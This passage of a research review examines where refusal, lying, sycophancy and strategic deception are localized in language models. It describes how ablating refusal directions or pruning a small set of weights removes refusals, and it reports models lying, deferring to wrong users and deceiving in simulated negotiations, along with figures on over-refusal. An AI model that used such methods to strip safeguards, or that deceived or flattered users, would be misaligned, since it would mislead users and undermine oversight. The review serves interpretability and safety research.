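Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions act independently. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one that Arditi and colleagues had used, but ablating it still weakened the averaged direction in later layers. This can happen because later layers can use one direction to compute another. The researchers therefore searched for directions that could be ablated without changing one another's strength at any layer. They found several, and each reduced refusal more than a random direction did, though the effect shrank with each additional direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together reduced refusal more than ablating the averaged direction alone.

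That last result is the best evidence for more than one mechanism, but it has two weaknesses. If the averaged direction is an imperfect estimate of the best single direction, several directions could beat it just by capturing more of the same signal. The search also used target replies generated by ablating or adding the averaged direction, so it favoured directions with the same effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

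A gradient search can also find directions that the model doesn't normally use, as it did in the debate over dormant pathways. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimized text could change the strength of one of their independent directions. The direction therefore responds to input, but this doesn't show that the model uses it for ordinary requests. The evidence supports one dominant direction and leaves open how much the others contribute to refusal.

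### Judging harm and refusing

It is also unclear whether the averaged direction represents harm, refusal or both, because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests used to compute it and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

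Chat prompts include a few fixed tokens after the user's request. Zhao and colleagues compared activity at the last token of the request with activity at the last token of the whole prompt. Activity at the end of the request grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful, even when the model made the wrong decision, while activity at the end of the prompt grouped them by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

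Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

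The result for the harmfulness direction is informative, but the result for the refusal direction is ambiguous. "No" could mean that the model still judges the request harmless, or that the direction favours negative words. In an example from the researchers' slides, the request was harmful and adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which fits the second explanation better. A commenter on the researchers' post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a similar concern, and the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal.

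Later work supports the separation, although one of the causal tests did not replicate in every model. *HARC* (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, with the largest gap in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. A similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a test that compared the harm direction with random directions and matched the size of the change.

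Because recognizing harm is separate from refusing, a model can stop refusing without losing its ability to recognize harm. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal harmfulness signal. A study that localizes the refusal direction has therefore localized only the later part of the process, and different parts of the model may be involved in recognizing harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

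### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible or unclear. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human.

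In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or ability formed another. Zhao and colleagues found more consistent refusal directions, but they compared only categories of risk, so the two findings are compatible.

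Despite these differences, adding almost any of the 11 directions had a similar effect. Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the intact model refused 50% of each. At the strengths they report, most directions raised both refusal rates to between 90% and 100%. The replies differed mainly in wording. A direction for questions that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human, while a direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

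Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because directions that make a model refuse nearly everything can't differ much in their refusal rates. Tests at lower strengths showed a similar trade-off between correct and wrongful refusals, which makes the result more convincing. The direction for incomplete questions in Qwen was a clear exception. Adding it had almost no effect, leaving refusals at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones.

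The similarity could arise because the separate directions are different mixtures of a shared refusal signal and signals for particular reasons or styles. In Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues found a small core of learned features that many categories share, plus many others that appear in only one or a few. Adding an average of ten refusal features raised both kinds of refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

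Ablation is a better test of whether the categories depend on the same direction. After the researchers ablated the safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of several kinds of non-safety request. Ablating a direction built from all 11 categories had a much broader effect. It stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen on a common set of harmful requests that the intact models had refused. In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 separate directions stopped at most 14%.

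A simple model shows how ablating the average of 11 category directions could affect refusal much more than ablating any one of them. Suppose each category's direction is an equal mix of a shared direction and one specific to that category, so that any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Ablating one of them removes half of the shared signal, which may not be enough to change the decision. Averaging all 11 keeps the shared direction but shrinks the category-specific ones, so ablating the average removes 92% of the shared signal.

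This doesn't fully explain the numbers, though. Ablating the main safety direction stopped only 2% of refusals in Gemma, 14% in Llama and 13% in Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the ablation made safety refusals collapse. Arditi and colleagues had found large effects in the same Llama and Qwen models. The evidence for a shared signal is reasonably good, but the exact percentages need replication.

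These results also help explain how several directions can represent refusal while one largely controls it. Suppose early layers represent fraud and poison along separate directions, and a later layer adds the two into a single signal, along a third direction, that triggers refusal. Adding any of the three directions causes a refusal. Ablating the fraud or poison direction stops only refusals about that topic, but ablating the third stops both kinds. So three directions can cause refusal, but only the third is needed for every refusal.

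### Refusing harmless requests by mistake

A model may refuse to translate a violent sentence or label its sentiment, even though the task is harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* tests whether these wrongful refusals, called over-refusals, use the same direction as correct ones. It computed a separate direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single best direction could capture.

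| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing harmless requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points |

Over-refusal takes more dimensions in all three models, but the difference is large only in Llama. The two average refusal directions were also much less alike in Llama, with a cosine similarity of 0.67, than in Gemma, where it was 0.90. The evidence that over-refusal has a clearly different structure therefore comes mostly from Llama.

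In Llama, activity in the middle layers grouped prompts by task, and over-refused prompts stayed close to answered prompts for the same task. The differences between over-refused and answered prompts were small and pointed in different directions for different tasks. Small differences are more sensitive to sampling error, which makes the directions look more varied than they are. The main Llama dataset had only 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. A larger dataset had 233 and showed the same clustering, but some of its tasks produced three or fewer. Comparing directions from two halves of the data for each task would show how much of the variation is noise.

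The difference also appeared when the researchers intervened. Ablating the direction for harmful requests lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. An intervention tailored to each task eliminated over-refusals and lowered correct refusals to 30%. This result supports the idea that over-refusal depends partly on the task. But even the tailored intervention removed more than half of the correct refusals, so the two mechanisms overlap.

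A probe could distinguish the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer. As the paper notes, this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the prompts for the two kinds came from different datasets and used different wording.

### Weights that matter for safety

Directions describe a model's activity but don't show which weights produce it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the individual weights of the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models. The paper calls these weights neurons, but each is a single entry in a weight matrix, so their count isn't comparable with counts of MLP neurons.

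In one study, researchers scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then looked for weights that ranked highly for safety but not for general ability. In the 7B model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights eliminated nearly all refusals, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before the removal.

Three percent of a seven-billion-parameter model is still about 200 million weights. The damage to general ability may also be larger than it looks. Three of the six tests have two possible answers per question and the other three have four, so guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

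Counting ranks, the independent operations within a weight matrix, gave stronger evidence for specificity. Changing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, greatly reduced refusal. After one such change, the model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests hardly changed, at 0.58. Six tests can't cover everything the model does, however.

Wei and colleagues had to exclude weights needed for general ability from the safety weights they removed. Without this step, removing the highest-scoring safety weights cut accuracy to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety rank cut it to 0.38. Both are close to guessing, so the weights that matter most for refusing also matter for general ability.

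The study also found that the parts of the model where harmfulness can be detected differ from the parts that control refusal. In the 7B model, probes on more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best probes disrupted refusal less specifically than removing the selected weights.

Training can change a model's refusals without changing the weights identified as important to them. When Wei and colleagues held high-scoring safety weights fixed during further training on ordinary instructions, refusals still declined in most of the conditions they tested. They suggest that the training created routes around the existing mechanism.

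### Is there a safety subspace?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in the title, which seems to contradict the results on weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters. For each, they compared the weights before and after alignment training to find the main directions of change. They repeated the analysis on versions they had trained specifically for safety.

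The researchers next trained the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful replies. They wanted to test whether the main directions of the alignment update mattered more for the harmful training than for the maths, as they should if they were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of the new weight change along those directions preserved more of both the maths gains and the harmfulness than keeping a random part of similar size. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along those directions, both declined.

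They also measured how much the main subspaces of different weight changes overlap. With perpendicular directions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ spanning one subspace and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ spanning the other, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{\min(k,m)} \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (a_i \cdot b_j)^2$$

The overlap score is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 when the two are perpendicular. For the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. If alignment and harmful training acted on a common safety subspace, we might expect their updates to overlap more than the maths and harmful updates did.

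The two studies' main results are compatible because the studies count different parts and use different controls. Suppose one piece of a weight matrix scores 10 for refusing and 10 for ordinary tasks, perhaps because it helps the model write grammatical sentences, and another scores 3 for refusing and 0 for ordinary tasks. A search for the most important safety piece finds the first, which suggests that safety and general ability are entangled. A search that first excludes what ordinary tasks need finds the second. Wei and colleagues found both patterns. Their top safety weights were also essential for general ability until they excluded the weights important to both.

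Ponkshe and colleagues had no such exclusion step. They examined the largest directions in each weight change, which tend to affect many abilities. They also studied how new training interacts with those directions, whereas Wei and colleagues tested whether existing refusals persist after parts of the model are removed. A weight can be necessary for refusal even if it is not among those that later training changes most.

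Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety "is not linearly separable" from general learning. Taken literally, this conflicts with the results of Wei and colleagues, because the low-rank pieces they removed are also linear, and removing them harmed refusal far more than performance on the ordinary tests. Both studies included a 7B Llama 2 model, so model size can't explain the disagreement. The evidence from weight changes supports a narrower conclusion, that the dominant subspaces of alignment training aren't specific to safety.

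The same caution applies to their test of activity. They compared the main subspaces of activity on harmful and useful prompts and found substantial overlap, sometimes more than between two sets of harmful prompts. This test could easily miss a single refusal direction. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share 99 directions and differ in one, their overlap is 0.99, even if that one direction controls refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction ranks in the lowest tenth of directions by variance, so a comparison of the highest-variance directions would probably leave it out.

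A direct test would be to take the weight changes that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, remove everything that overlaps with useful training, and check whether what remains affects refusal more than a random piece of the same size does. Until someone runs this test, the best-supported reading is that most safety-relevant weights also support general ability, while a smaller set is relatively specific to refusal.

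### Differences between model families

The refusal direction is also more specific in some models than in others. As described earlier, ablating it in OLMo-3 hardly affected moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson found that the same kind of ablation in Llama-3.1-8B lowered moral judgment accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.75. Refusal in Llama is therefore easier to describe with one direction than to separate from other abilities.

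A likely reason is that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on a narrow harm signal, while refusal in Llama draws on moral content more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activity between matched requests, first in full and then only within a subspace that represents moral content. In OLMo-3, the subspace swap produced 24% of the full swap's effect on refusal and 66% of its effect on moral judgment, compared with 85% and 79% in Llama.

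The OLMo-3 estimate is based on only 42 pairs of requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 41%. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and were too uncertain to classify. The difference between OLMo-3 and Llama is large enough to take seriously, but four models are too few to tell whether it comes from architecture, training data or alignment methods.

The models also seem to make the refusal decision at different depths. In Llama, swapping out harmful content changed refusal consistently before layer 15, but not at layer 16, where the researcher measured the refusal direction. In OLMo-3, the swap still changed refusal at the layer where the researcher measured its refusal direction. A study that intervened only in Llama's later layers could miss the earlier effect and conclude that harmful content has little influence on refusal.

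### Larger models and reasoning models

The original single-direction result covers models of up to 72 billion parameters, but most later studies used smaller ones. Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, and the weight studies used models of at most 13 billion. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models supported higher-dimensional refusal cones. They suggest this is because larger models have longer residual stream vectors, which leave more room for distinct directions. If the pattern continues, frontier models will have more directions that can cause refusal, but this wouldn't by itself show that their decisions depend on more of them.

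Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. This is compatible with many features feeding a common refusal signal, as in the smaller models. But they counted the features in a stand-in for the model, so the result can't show whether a single direction controls refusal in Claude itself.

In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, activity just before the reply varied along about 13 effective dimensions, compared with 9 to 15 in the three models that answer directly. This count is based on variance, so it isn't specific to refusal. During the reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction, which suggests that refusal is related to harm there too. But this is a correlation, with no swapping experiment like the one that supports the OLMo-3 result.

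The reasoning can also change the decision. When Reblitz-Richardson altered the analysis that comes before the answer, GPT-OSS went from answering to refusing on all seven harmless requests tested. Altering the analysis also moved it from refusing to answering on six of ten harmful requests, and on five of the ten in a repeat. The strength of the refusal direction changed as well, but random directions changed as much in about one in five comparisons, so this doesn't establish that the reasoning changed the decisions through the refusal direction.

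These samples are small, but they show a problem with applying the earlier methods to reasoning models. A direction measured just before the answer may control the final step even though the model made the decision hundreds of tokens earlier. To measure how localized such a refusal is, researchers would need to score parts throughout the reasoning, counting each token position separately. They would then need to test whether the same parts matter when the model reaches the same decision by a different argument.

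## How localized lying and deception are

A few attention heads seem to have a large influence on whether a model lies, but the number depends heavily on how researchers count them. The evidence is clearest when a model is instructed to say something false. For agreeing with a user's mistake, the main result comes from a small model, and it's unclear whether it holds for large ones. For misleading someone to gain an advantage, the evidence about heads covers only cases where the model commits to the deception abruptly.

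### Lying on instruction

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to lie about simple true-or-false statements. With the most effective instructions, it often got fewer than 5% right. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have worked out the truth to be wrong so often.

The researchers then copied the outputs of attention heads at the last 25 tokens of the prompt from an honest run into a lying run. Copying every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find which of these 320 heads mattered, they left out each one in turn, using 50 statements about science. Accuracy fell for only 46 heads, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. Copying just those 46 raised accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83%, which was better than copying all 320. Some of the other heads may have made the honest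 answer less likely.

The count of 46 heads depends partly on how the search was done. The search used 50 statements and counted a head only if leaving it out changed at least one answer, so it missed smaller contributions. It also covered only five of the model's 80 layers. The mechanism is less compact when tokens are counted as well as heads. Copying the 46 heads at the last token alone raised accuracy to 9%, compared with 35% for the last five tokens and 70% for the last 15.

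The effect also depended on the wording of the instruction. When the prompt told the model to answer "in a lying manner", copying the 46 heads raised its accuracy on science statements from 2.5% to 88%. When the prompt said "in an inaccurate manner", accuracy started at the same level but rose only to 44%. So the 46 heads may have more to do with following certain instructions than with lying in general.

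Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, removed attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B instead of copying them. They chose the heads one at a time, each time adding the head that most reduced lying when removed along with those already chosen. They tested the model on questions it rarely got wrong when asked directly but nearly always got wrong when told to lie. After they set 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero, the model told to lie was wrong only about as often as when asked directly.

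General damage is unlikely to explain this result, because it should produce more wrong answers, not fewer. But the result shows only that lying depends on these heads, which could be a bottleneck in a larger mechanism. Huan and colleagues found other parts of the mechanism in the MLP blocks at the template tokens, the fixed tokens that follow the user's question in a chat prompt. Setting these blocks to zero, five layers at a time, often made the model tell the truth if the layers were among the first 15.

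They also blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information moves. The template tokens seem to receive information about the question's subject around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

The MLP blocks at the template tokens mattered much less when the model answered truthfully. This suggests that they are specific to lying, but answering truthfully is also an easier task. A closer control would be a similarly difficult task that doesn't involve lying, such as naming the capital of a neighbouring country.

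### A truth direction that turns around

When a model lies, its representation of truth also changes between layers. Campbell and colleagues trained probes on individual heads to tell true statements from false ones. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest prompts also worked on lying prompts. After about layer 23, some were right only 10% of the time, so they usually labeled true statements false and false statements true.

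Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed this change through Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. At each layer, they computed the direction from the average activity on false statements to the average on true ones, separately for honest and lying prompts. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite by the final layers.

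The same rotation appeared when they told a model to agree with a user's wrong claim. They also report it in role-play without any instruction to lie, for example when the model acts as a salesman with a reason to exaggerate. But it also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. That task involves no falsehood, so the rotation isn't a distinctive sign of lying.

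Yang and colleagues then patched average activity from lying prompts into honest runs, one head at a time. A handful of heads in the middle layers had a large effect, but most heads had little or none. Patching the top heads together changed the answers and rotated the truth direction, whereas patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the lie and the rotation probably share a cause, but don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

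It is also possible that nothing rotates. Suppose a model represents whether a statement is true along one line, with strength $a$, and the answer it is about to give along a perpendicular line, with strength $b$. On honest prompts the two agree, so the measured truth direction is $(a, b)$. On lying prompts the answer is reversed, so the direction is $(a, -b)$. The cosine similarity between them is

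$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

Before the model has formed an answer, $b$ is 0 and the similarity is 1. The similarity falls to 0 when the two signals are equally strong, and to −0.83 when $a = 0.3$ and $b = 1$. The measured direction appears to reverse even though both lines stay fixed. Campbell and colleagues also left open whether the flip they saw concerned truth, intent or the answer words. Training one probe on honest and lying prompts together would help settle this, because a fixed truth line should remain readable in late layers under both kinds of prompt.

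The answer affects how researchers should count dimensions. If the truth direction rotates between layers, a model could use one dimension at every layer but appear to use two when researchers pool the layers. If there are two fixed directions, a method that counts readable directions, such as repeated projection, could find both even if the decision depends on only one. In either case, a direction measured at one layer may mean something different at another.

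### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The model may fail to detect the mistake, or it may detect it and agree anyway. Pandey (2026) argues for the second explanation in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, based on twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey measured how much each head's output at the last token differed between right and wrong answers, then did the same for plain true-or-false statements about other facts. In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey counted the top $\sqrt{N}$ on each task as important. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks, with a median of 67%. By chance, only about one head would be the same.

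In the true-or-false task that Pandey calls "factual lying", the model only judges whether a statement is true. Pandey also compared sycophancy with explicit instructions to lie in seven models, and found an overlap in heads of 25% to 74%, with a median of 36%. In Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy and instructed lying shared 6 of the top 15 heads, hardly more than the 5 of 15 shared by sycophancy and a control task that didn't involve correctness. The evidence for shared heads is therefore stronger for noticing errors than for lying.

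The scores also measure changes in a head's activity, which may have little effect on the answer. Pandey checked this in three of the smaller models by patching heads one at a time and comparing the top 15 for each task. The tasks shared 10 of these heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where two-thirds of the top heads were shared when ranked by activity scores.

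Two tasks can also share heads without sharing a direction. Agreement with opinions that have no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, involved many of the same heads, but they wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (cosine similarity below 0.14). By comparison, the directions for sycophancy and for judging statements had similarities between 0.44 and 0.73 in the six models tested. Counting shared heads alone would not reveal this difference.

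When the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B were set to zero, the model agreed with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads are therefore necessary for resisting the user, not for agreeing. This is good evidence that the model can judge facts without them, and that deference depends on more than knowledge.

Pandey chose these heads partly because they respond to false statements in the true-or-false task, yet the model does that task equally well without them, which is also a problem for the idea of a shared circuit. Either other parts of the model can make the judgement, or the heads' activity has little influence on it. Zeroing the heads might also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question of the form "Am I correct?" Comparing how often it agrees with users who are right, before and after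 zeroing, would help to test this.

In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect, reducing deference instead of increasing it. The intact model agreed with every wrong user, and without the shared heads its agreement rate fell by 61 points. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same score, so this doesn't show that the model retained any knowledge.

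### Does the mechanism become redundant in larger models?

In the largest models, removing the shared heads had little effect. Pandey concludes that the heads are still sufficient at 70 billion parameters but no longer necessary, because larger models have redundant routes to the same behaviour. The table compares the main tests.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
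| Shared heads | 13 of 208 (6.3%) | 57 of 5,120 (1.1%) | 51 of 5,120 (1.0%) |
| Sycophancy in the intact model | 28% | 39% | 3.5% |
| Replacement value | zero | average | average |
| Change in sycophancy | +53 points | +3.5 points | +3 points |

Redundancy is plausible, since self-repair occurs even in GPT-2 small. But the tests also differ in several other ways. The $\sqrt{N}$ rule selects a smaller share of the heads in a larger model, so the 70B tests removed about 1% of the heads, while the Gemma test removed 6%. Removing 6% from a 70B model would require ablating 320 heads. Pandey also notes the small share, but interprets it as a sign that redundant routes can absorb the loss.

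The small share of heads replaced probably isn't the whole explanation, since Pandey found a clear effect in Gemma 2 27B from replacing 26 of 1,472 heads (1.8%) with their averages. But that result also makes it harder to attribute the change to size, because the effect is present in a 27B Gemma model and absent in a 70B Llama model, which come from different families. As Pandey acknowledges, the two Llama models share the same base weights, so they are not independent evidence about scale.

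Pandey also suggests that Llama 3.3's low starting rate of sycophancy left little room for change. But a rate of 3.5% has plenty of room to rise, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised it by 27 points. A better version of this explanation is that the model scored disagreeing so far above agreeing that a moderate shift toward agreeing didn't change its answers. Measuring the gap between the two scores would reveal such a shift.

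Pandey reports a measurement that may count against redundancy. Intervening on the shared heads moved the gap by 4.60 in Llama 3.3 70B and by 3.91 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, the same intervention on heads with similarly large weights moved it by 0.17. The caption of the results table describes the intervention as setting the heads to zero, but the accompanying text calls it patching. If the caption is right, removing the heads has a large effect at 70B after all.

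The claim that the heads are sufficient also holds only in a weak sense. In Llama 3.1 70B, Pandey patched in the shared heads' activity from prompts where the user was right. This closed 13.1% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 0.7% for random heads. The heads clearly have an influence, but a set sufficient in the usual sense would close most of the gap. Removing the sycophancy direction doesn't test the heads either, because any part of the model can write to that direction.

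In smaller models, Pandey ablated every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. With one head restored, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave sycophantic answers 41% of the time, compared with 1% when intact. This circuit behaves too differently from the full model to be faithful to it. A model with one working head can also hardly compare the user's claim with the facts, so it may answer "yes" by default.

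The search for backups described earlier would test redundancy directly. It would work best on several sizes of model from one family, with the same share of heads and the same replacement value each time. So far, the evidence shows that the tests give different results in small and large models, but it doesn't explain the difference.

The two Llama models have similar head scores but behave very differently. Meta's updated training cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. A list of active heads is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will defer to users.

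### Finding the point of commitment

Models can also deceive without being told to, when the situation rewards it. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied this in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can ask where the decision occurs in the reasoning as well as in the network.

The study used five simulated settings. In the card game Bluff, a player puts cards face down and may misstate what they are. In the other four, a maze guide earns more if the explorer takes longer, a financial adviser earns the most from the worst product, a car seller can conceal faults, and a job candidate can invent a better offer. Because the simulation contains the true facts, a program can label each action as honest or deceptive. But the labels are imperfect. Any maze direction that isn't on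 a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

To locate the decision, Merrill and Srivastava kept the reasoning up to the end of some sentence $k$ and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that ended in deception estimates how committed the model already was:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive continuations after sentence } k}{50}$$

Suppose this share is 10% after the first sentence, 14% after the second, 62% after the third and 70% after the fourth. The model's commitment then forms mostly in the third sentence, even if that sentence contains nothing false. Sampling after every sentence would take too much computation, so the researchers first searched for a point where the share exceeded 50%, then sampled more densely where it rose fastest. They sampled at about 14 or 15 points in each piece of reasoning.

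A sentence counted as a commitment point if it raised the share by more than 30 percentage points, about three times the sampling error in the difference between two estimates. Human readers largely agreed with the results. When they saw the reasoning up to just before a commitment point, the majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. This rose to 79% when they also saw the commitment point.

Sharp commitment points turned out to be uncommon in most of the models.

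| Model | Deceptive cases with a sharp turn to deception | Honest cases with a sharp turn to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

When there was a sharp turn to deception, it came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. The frequency of sharp turns varied widely between settings. Qwen-7B had one in 82% of its deceptive maze cases, while Qwen-14B had one in only 2% of its deceptive job negotiations.

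In a case without a sharp turn, the model may have decided gradually. If the share rises from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points, no sentence qualifies as a sharp turn. The model may also have been close to a decision before it began to reason. If the share starts at 80%, it needs to rise by only 20 points in a deceptive case, so it can't jump by 30 unless it falls first. In an honest case with the same starting point, the share has to fall by 80 points, which leaves room for a sharp turn.

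This could explain much of the pattern in the table. GPT-OSS-20B has few sharp turns to deception and many to honesty, as we would expect if it deceived by default in these settings. Qwen-7B shows the reverse. Comparing cases with similar shares before the first sentence would help separate gradual decisions from early ones. The 30-point threshold also matters, because about two-thirds of the changes larger than 10 points were smaller than 20.

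### Heads at the point of commitment

Merrill and Srivastava next looked for heads that support the turn to deception. They took the reasoning just before a commitment point and compared the deceptive sentence that followed with an honest continuation from the same place. They estimated each head's effect with attribution patching, then tested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more heads. They chose the smallest set that, when patched, at least halved the deceptive sentence's average per-token probability on a sample of Bluff games.

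The sets contained between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. The table shows how much patching reduced the deceptive sentence's probability in other Bluff games. Layer-matched heads are random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. For the last column, the researchers patched the chosen heads with average activity from unrelated deceptive sentences rather than activity from an honest one.

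| Model | Heads chosen | Chosen heads | Random heads | Layer-matched heads | Chosen heads, deceptive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 34.3% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4% | 27.9% | 25.2% | 67.1% |

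In every model, the chosen heads had a much larger effect than either random set. The chosen heads also reduced the probability by 31% to 77% in the other settings. Since the researchers chose them using only Bluff, the heads can't be responding just to details of the card game.

In GPT-OSS-20B, activity from other deceptive sentences (last column) suppressed the original sentence almost as much as honest activity did. Most of the effect in that model may come from disturbing important heads, whatever the source of the new activity. The difference is larger in the Qwen models, at 19 to 25 points, which is better evidence that the heads carry something specific to honesty or deception.

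Even that difference could arise because the honest activity came from a continuation of the same reasoning, while the deceptive activity came from unrelated cases and so probably disturbed the model in other ways. A fairer control would use activity from a different deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning. If that activity suppressed the original sentence as much as the honest activity did, the heads would matter for choosing the next sentence but not for choosing between honesty and deception.

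Lowering the probability of one sentence also may not make the model honest, since it could express the same plan in other words. To test actual behaviour in Qwen-7B, the researchers shifted the chosen heads' activity towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut. This modestly reduced the deception rate, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. Merrill and Srivastava point out that the model could commit to deception again after the intervention ended.

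The head sets also describe only deception with a sharp commitment point, which is about one in six deceptive cases for GPT-OSS-20B. When a decision forms gradually, or before the reasoning starts, different heads or more heads could be involved.

### What "compact" means

All of these studies report that a small share of heads has a large effect, but each uses a different rule to select those heads.

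| Study | Rule for including a head | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | leaving it out of the patch lowers accuracy on 50 statements | 46 of 5,120 (0.9%) |
| Huan and colleagues | zeroing it is among the steps that bring lying down to the ordinary error rate | 12 of 1,024 (1.2%) |
| Pandey | it is in the top $\sqrt{N}$ for both tasks | 13 of 208 (6.3%) to 57 of 5,120 (1.1%) |
| Merrill and Srivastava | it is in the smallest tested set that halves a sentence's probability | 8 of 1,024 (0.8%) to 128 of 1,536 (8.3%) |

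These rules could give very different counts for the same mechanism. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads with effects that add up. Ten of them contribute 5% each, another 100 contribute 0.4% each, and the remaining 890 together account for the last 10%. A rule that requires half of the effect selects ten heads. A rule that requires 90% selects 110, and the $\sqrt{N}$ rule selects 32 regardless of the effects.

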